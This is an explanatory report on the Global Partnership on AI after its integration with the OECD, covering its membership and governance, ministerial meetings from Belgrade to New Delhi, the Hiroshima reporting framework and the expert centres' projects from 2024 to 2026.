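The partnership began with every country that belonged to either organisation. The OECD had 38 members, and GPAI added six countries from outside it: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. OECD (2024) announced the total as 44 countries across six continents. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described this as growth from 29 countries to 44, but the 29 were 28 countries and the European Union, which takes part in the new partnership without being one of the 44. Sixteen OECD countries, including Switzerland, Norway and Chile, therefore entered GPAI without having applied.

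GPAI's concept note defines "equal footing" as no distinction between members in how the partnership operates. India and Senegal have the same say as France on the work programme, new members and observers, and working methods. The principle also applies to secretariat jobs. The OECD ordinarily recruits officials from its own member countries, but in June 2024 it was arranging for citizens of all 44 GPAI members to compete for these posts on merit. The transitional leadership followed the same principle. India, as GPAI's chair, was to lead the Plenary for the rest of 2024 with Slovakia, which chaired the OECD's working party on AI. Serbia would follow in 2025 with a co-chair chosen by the Plenary.

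This equality is limited. The partnership approves its own budget, but that budget becomes part of the overall OECD budget, which the OECD's members adopt. The six other countries also work under procedural and financial rules they did not help write. They can help set specific working methods by consensus within those rules, which may be enough for most day-to-day decisions. But the six would have no vote in settling a dispute about the OECD's spending priorities.

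### The centres and the new office in Tokyo

A third centre opened in Tokyo during these changes. Japan based its case for the centre on the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative that in October 2023 produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Japan wanted GPAI projects to help put those texts into practice and to gather evidence for policy on generative AI. On 1 December the G7 digital ministers welcomed projects supported by the future centre, and GPAI's ministers approved its creation twelve days later.

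Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research body, set up the centre on 1 July 2024, the day after the old hosting arrangement expired. Its first head was Yuko Harayama, an economist and former member of Japan's science and technology council, according to NICT's *Establishment of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024). She had also worked at the OECD, where she became deputy director of the science directorate in 2010. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Establishment of the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024), the new centre, like the older two, was to provide operational and administrative help for GPAI experts' research.

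The new terms made the secretariat, not the centres, responsible for coordinating the merged expert community. CEIMIA, Inria and NICT each received a seat on the Steering Group and observer status in the Plenary, so they can propose projects and argue for them but cannot vote. Their home countries continue to fund them. The terms also invited every member to name national AI institutes that could work with the centres, so other countries could host practical work without creating their own centres.

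The centres kept some room to act independently. If they or the experts want to run a project outside the common work programme, GPAI's terms let them use a separate, affiliated brand. They must first notify the members through the secretariat, and the members have three weeks to comment on the project and its use of the brand. *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, on the OECD's AI website, now calls these "GPAI Associated Projects". They do not need the Plenary's approval, but they cannot draw on the partnership's budget. The centre's own government or another sponsor must fund them, much as before 2024.

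## The secretariat's work since the integration, 2024 to 2026

Government delegates from the merged partnership first met in Paris in November 2024. They considered a draft plan of about 20 projects for 2025, but some OECD countries raised concerns about the adoption procedure and the timetable, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2024). The Plenary postponed its decision for further consultations. The new consensus rule had let a few governments delay the plan briefly. By June 2025 the Plenary was already reviewing progress on it, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Center’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025).

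There was also some confusion about what had merged and what the result was called. *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, DeMello's article for the research firm Emerj, described a merger between GPAI and the OECD AI Policy Observatory, an online platform. NICT called the new arrangement "GPAI 2.0". At the Belgrade summit on 3 and 4 December, GPAI (2024) confirmed that its official name was simply GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

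### The Belgrade summit

Jelena Begović, Serbia's science minister, chaired the first ministerial Council since the integration, held in Belgrade. The meeting record from GPAI (2025) lists heads of delegation from 36 of the 44 countries. All six countries from outside the OECD took part. Of the eight absent countries, six had entered GPAI automatically through their OECD membership. This pattern suggests that some automatic members were initially less interested than countries that had applied, though the absences may have had other causes.

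The Belgrade declaration promised work on subjects including employment, intellectual property, sustainable agriculture and biotechnology. One participant suggested adding a reference to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO had a representative at the meeting, but Begović replied that members did not fully agree on this and proposed keeping the negotiated text.

Every delegation supported the text, but one needed more time for approval at home. EU member states finished their written approval on 19 December, according to the Council of the European Union. Tanjug (2024), the Serbian news agency, reported the formal adoption on 26 December.

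The record also shows that the secretariat's role had grown. Karine Perset, acting head of the OECD's division for AI and emerging digital technologies, reported to ministers on the Plenary and outlined the projects for 2025. The experts had drawn up the project proposals under the old rules. The attendance list has seven names under "Secretariat". It is the nearest thing to a published staff list, but some of the seven may have had other duties and some colleagues may have stayed in Paris.

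### From Bratislava to New Delhi

France, Serbia and Slovakia hosted a GPAI ministerial meeting in Paris in early 2025. Ministers from GPAI, OECD and EU countries attended, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*. One came from Romania, which was not a GPAI member.

Slovakia planned to host the next full summit. In May 2025 it told its EU partners that ministers would meet in Bratislava on 25 and 26 November and adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" (Council of the European Union, *Global Partnership on AI Summit*, 2025). Slovakia held an AI forum that week to mark its 25 years in the OECD. Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, lists the forum's three events as a high-level AI summit, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* has no entry after Belgrade, so the GPAI Council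 meeting planned for Bratislava probably did not take place. The OECD does not appear to have explained why.

Delegates discussed the 2026 plan at a working-level meeting in Paris from 12 to 14 November 2025, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). The Council then met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during India's AI Impact Summit. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, and Bae Kyunghoon, South Korea's science minister, co-chaired the meeting. Their countries had taken over GPAI's leadership that year, according to IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India*.

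The meeting produced a summary but no declaration. A summary spares governments the line-by-line negotiation and home approvals that followed Belgrade, but it also commits them to less. In the summary, GPAI (2026) listed the ministers' main projects for the future:

- more data on AI policies, computing capacity and investment
- a reporting system for the Hiroshima code of conduct that more organisations could use
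- further analysis of agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision
- a larger catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI
- a policy toolkit for governments, including those outside GPAI
- a study of AI in agriculture and other priority sectors.

### Malta, Saudi Arabia and the values test

The Council also welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, the first new members since the integration, bringing the membership to 46 countries plus the European Union. Neither country belongs to the OECD, so both must pay the annual membership fee.

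A country applying to join GPAI writes to the secretariat, which may invite it to complete a form and to attend GPAI meetings while members consider its application. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* requires applicants to adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, to show a proactive role in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights" at home and abroad, and to be able to nominate experts in the subject.

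Malta was an easy addition to GPAI. It is an EU member state, and the Government of Malta's *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) described the partnership as a forum for responsible and "human-centric" AI, in language close to the OECD's.

Saudi Arabia's membership is harder to reconcile with the human rights condition. Its government based its case mainly on policy activity. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority leads the country's participation, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026). The authority's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, said Saudi Arabia was the first Arab member and hoped to extend the monitoring of AI risks to the Middle East. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* adds that the country had submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's observatory,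 the third most in the world.

Those submissions are evidence of administrative effort and a willingness to have policies compared, but they do not show that Saudi Arabia's use of AI respects human rights at home. GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed individual liberty and the "values of democracy" as core values in Belgrade fourteen months earlier, but Saudi Arabia has no elected national legislature.

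The best defence of the decision is that GPAI assesses AI policy, not whole political systems, and can influence a member more easily than an outsider. This would be more convincing if GPAI had published its assessment. In its summary, the Council presents both accessions as signs of growing interest in GPAI and does not discuss the human rights condition. Countries must also "sustain" the conditions after joining, but the OECD's membership page does not describe a procedure for checking that they do.

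Because admission requires consensus, any of the member democracies could have blocked Saudi Arabia's admission, including the United States, which had presented GPAI in 2020 as a project of democratic countries. Members may have read the condition narrowly or given more weight to Saudi Arabia's money and regional influence. Either way, they have made it harder to argue that democratic values determine who can join.

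### What OECD staff run for GPAI

The secretariat is now part of the OECD division that runs the organisation's other AI work. Sara Rendtorff-Smith has since become its head. She moderated an expert workshop on AI assurance, the methods for checking whether a system works as its developer promises. The speakers listed in the OECD's *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance* came from a British measurement laboratory, the standards bodies ISO and IEEE, a non-profit and South Korea's AI safety institute. Government delegates and members of the expert community could attend, and the programme included a session for countries to give their views.

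The merged expert community is organised into working groups that follow GPAI's work programme. Its size is uncertain. The OECD's GPAI page and CEIMIA both give a figure of over 500 experts, but *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, also on the OECD website, gives more than 240. Neither OECD page explains how the experts were counted. The page with the lower figure also gives an old total of 44 member countries, so the figure may be out of date. It may instead cover only the experts who work with the centres.

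Much of what the division now offers under the GPAI name started as OECD work. The OECD's timeline and later announcements give these origins:

| Activity | Origin |
|---|---|
| AI Policy Observatory | OECD, 2020 |
| Expert community | Separate OECD and GPAI networks, both from 2020 |
| Catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI | OECD, building on a comparison framework of 2021 |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD, before the merger |
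| Hiroshima reporting framework | OECD at the G7's request, launched in February 2025 |
| AI Policy Toolkit | OECD, with workshops from 2025 |
| Agentic AI project | OECD secretariat and GPAI's Tokyo centre, in the first joint work plan |

The incidents monitor collects media reports of harm involving AI and of hazards that could lead to harm. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, said in New Delhi that the monthly average had risen from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). Far more people were using AI by 2025, and journalists were paying it more attention, so the increase does not imply an equal rise in danger. The monitor is more useful for finding individual cases and new kinds of harm than for measuring the overall level of risk.

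The AI Policy Toolkit helps governments compare their policies with examples from elsewhere and decide what to do first. Staff developed it partly through workshops in Bangkok in 2025 and 2026. The OECD's *From dialogue to delivery* explains that officials there wanted help setting priorities and coordinating ministries, as well as a list of gaps. Singapore is the only GPAI member in Southeast Asia, so the toolkit also brings the OECD's approach to governments with no vote in GPAI. Japan and the United Kingdom supported this regional work, which shows that some activities still depend on interested governments even though the secretariat now has regular OECD funding.

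The toolkit does not rank countries. In February 2026, Cormann announced a separate AI Index that lets governments measure their progress in carrying out the OECD's Recommendation.

### What companies disclose under the Hiroshima framework

The reporting framework lets companies describe publicly how they follow the 11 voluntary actions in the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. It opened at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and organisations published 25 reports that year. Version 2.0 followed in late May 2026. It covers seven themes:

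- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- reporting on transparency
- governing the organisation and handling incidents
- showing where content came from and whether it is authentic
- research and investment
- advancing human and global interests.

In the first version, companies described their practices in their own words, which made their answers hard to compare. Several questions in version 2.0 combine tick-boxes with written explanations, so readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and see how each one applies it. The OECD also simplified the form for smaller firms and added questions about AI agents.

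Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. That is more than in all of 2025. But the new version was designed for a wider range of organisations, including firms that only use advanced AI, so the increase does not necessarily mean that more leading developers are reporting. The OECD will use reports received by 15 January 2027 in a fuller analysis.

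In the early results, 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents, for purposes that include customer service, legal research and healthcare. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 20 of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks from agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other software it connects to. Assessing the whole system matters because the same model poses very different risks when it can also send payments than when it can only draft an email.

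The figures depend on what organisations chose to disclose. Some may assess whole systems without saying so, and careful companies are probably more willing to report. The framework therefore reflects good practice better than it reflects the industry average. Companies that stay out also face no penalty under it.

### How the agentic AI project worked

The agentic AI project shows the new division of labour most clearly. The draft work plan of November 2024 assigned the project to the Tokyo centre. By June 2025 the OECD secretariat shared responsibility for it, and in November 2025 the centre presented a plan to collect examples of how organisations use agents. Experts at the workshop asked for a wider range of countries and subjects.

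At the June 2026 Plenary, Yuko Harayama, the centre's head, reported the results of interviews with companies and other organisations, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026). Merve Hickok, an adviser to the centre, then presented the findings to the expert community. On 15 September the OECD published *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) in its own series of AI papers, with GPAI among the keywords. The paper uses interviews across several regions and sectors to examine the uses, benefits and problems of agents, and seems to be the result of the Tokyo work.

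The project took 22 months from draft plan to publication, a long time given how quickly agents were improving. Governments could read a separate OECD report on the technology in the meantime, published in February 2026. They also heard the project's findings before publication. The centre and its experts gathered much of the evidence, but the publication record lists the OECD as the author, whereas an old GPAI report would have listed its experts.

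### The centres' own programme

Most of the centres' work now takes place outside this joint programme. Since the integration, CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, has focused more on associated projects. Its *Rapport d'activités* describes these as more exploratory than the consensus policy projects the OECD coordinates. The three centres call their joint structure a network operations centre.

They organise their projects in four formats. Innovation workshops bring experts and officials together to choose problems and sketch solutions, labs carry out research, incubators develop promising ideas with governments or sponsors, and academies turn the results into training. The Tokyo workshop of May 2025 drew more than 170 people, according to *Advancing human-centric AI*. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) reports that 75 people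 from over 15 countries met in Brazil a year later and worked on AI literacy, control over data, and cultural and linguistic diversity in AI models.

The centres planned nine associated projects for 2026 and have described seven of them publicly:

- **Scaling Responsible AI Solutions** pairs teams that are developing AI systems with expert mentors.
- **Government Data Sharing Roadmap** gives public bodies practical guidance on sharing data while protecting privacy.
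- **VIADUCT** looks for legal, technical and economic ways to make data available for training AI.
- **AI@Work Labs Network** connects laboratories that study how AI changes jobs.
- **Student communities** runs simulations, a competition and field research for students on three continents.
- **Multilingual and multicultural AI** aims to build data and models for languages and cultures that existing systems serve poorly.
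- **Living labs for impact** will collect examples of AI use and governance on an open website.

The first five projects on the list continue earlier work. The last two came out of the Tokyo workshop, so the workshops influence what the centres choose to do.

CEIMIA has some evidence that people use its results. By March 2025, it had counted 87 project outputs and more than 60 organisations that had tested or adopted them. Its most concrete example is Weave, an open collection of electricity data from more than two million British homes. The United Kingdom supported Weave with over £1.2 million, and people in more than 40 countries have downloaded the data. Researchers can use it to study local electricity demand even if no government acts on a GPAI report.

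The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, also remains closely tied to Canada. In 2024–25, 86% of its projects had a Canadian partner. In May 2026 it said that it intended to align its future work with Canada's national AI strategy. This may help secure its funding, but its national ties still conflict with its international role.

In 2023, GPAI helped plan a public challenge, the Global Challenge to Build Trust in the Age of Generative AI, which now receives little attention. Ministers did not mention it in the Belgrade declaration or among their main projects in February 2026, and it is unclear whether any entry reached the pilot stage.

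### Beside the AI summits and the United Nations

GPAI has increasingly met alongside larger events. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 continued in Seoul and Paris (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025) and reached New Delhi in 2026. These summits attract heads of government and much more publicity than GPAI's meetings. At least 78 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs, including countries outside GPAI such as Bangladesh and Ethiopia.

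The summits move from host to host, but GPAI has permanent staff who can continue a project after the ministers leave. The two can work together, as they did on the Hiroshima framework. It was launched publicly at the Paris summit, and OECD staff have since collected the reports and revised the questions.

The United Nations, whose Geneva dialogue was open to China, has a stronger claim than GPAI to represent the whole world. In 2025 the UN General Assembly also agreed to create an independent scientific panel to assess AI research for governments, much like the body Canada and France first had in mind in 2018.
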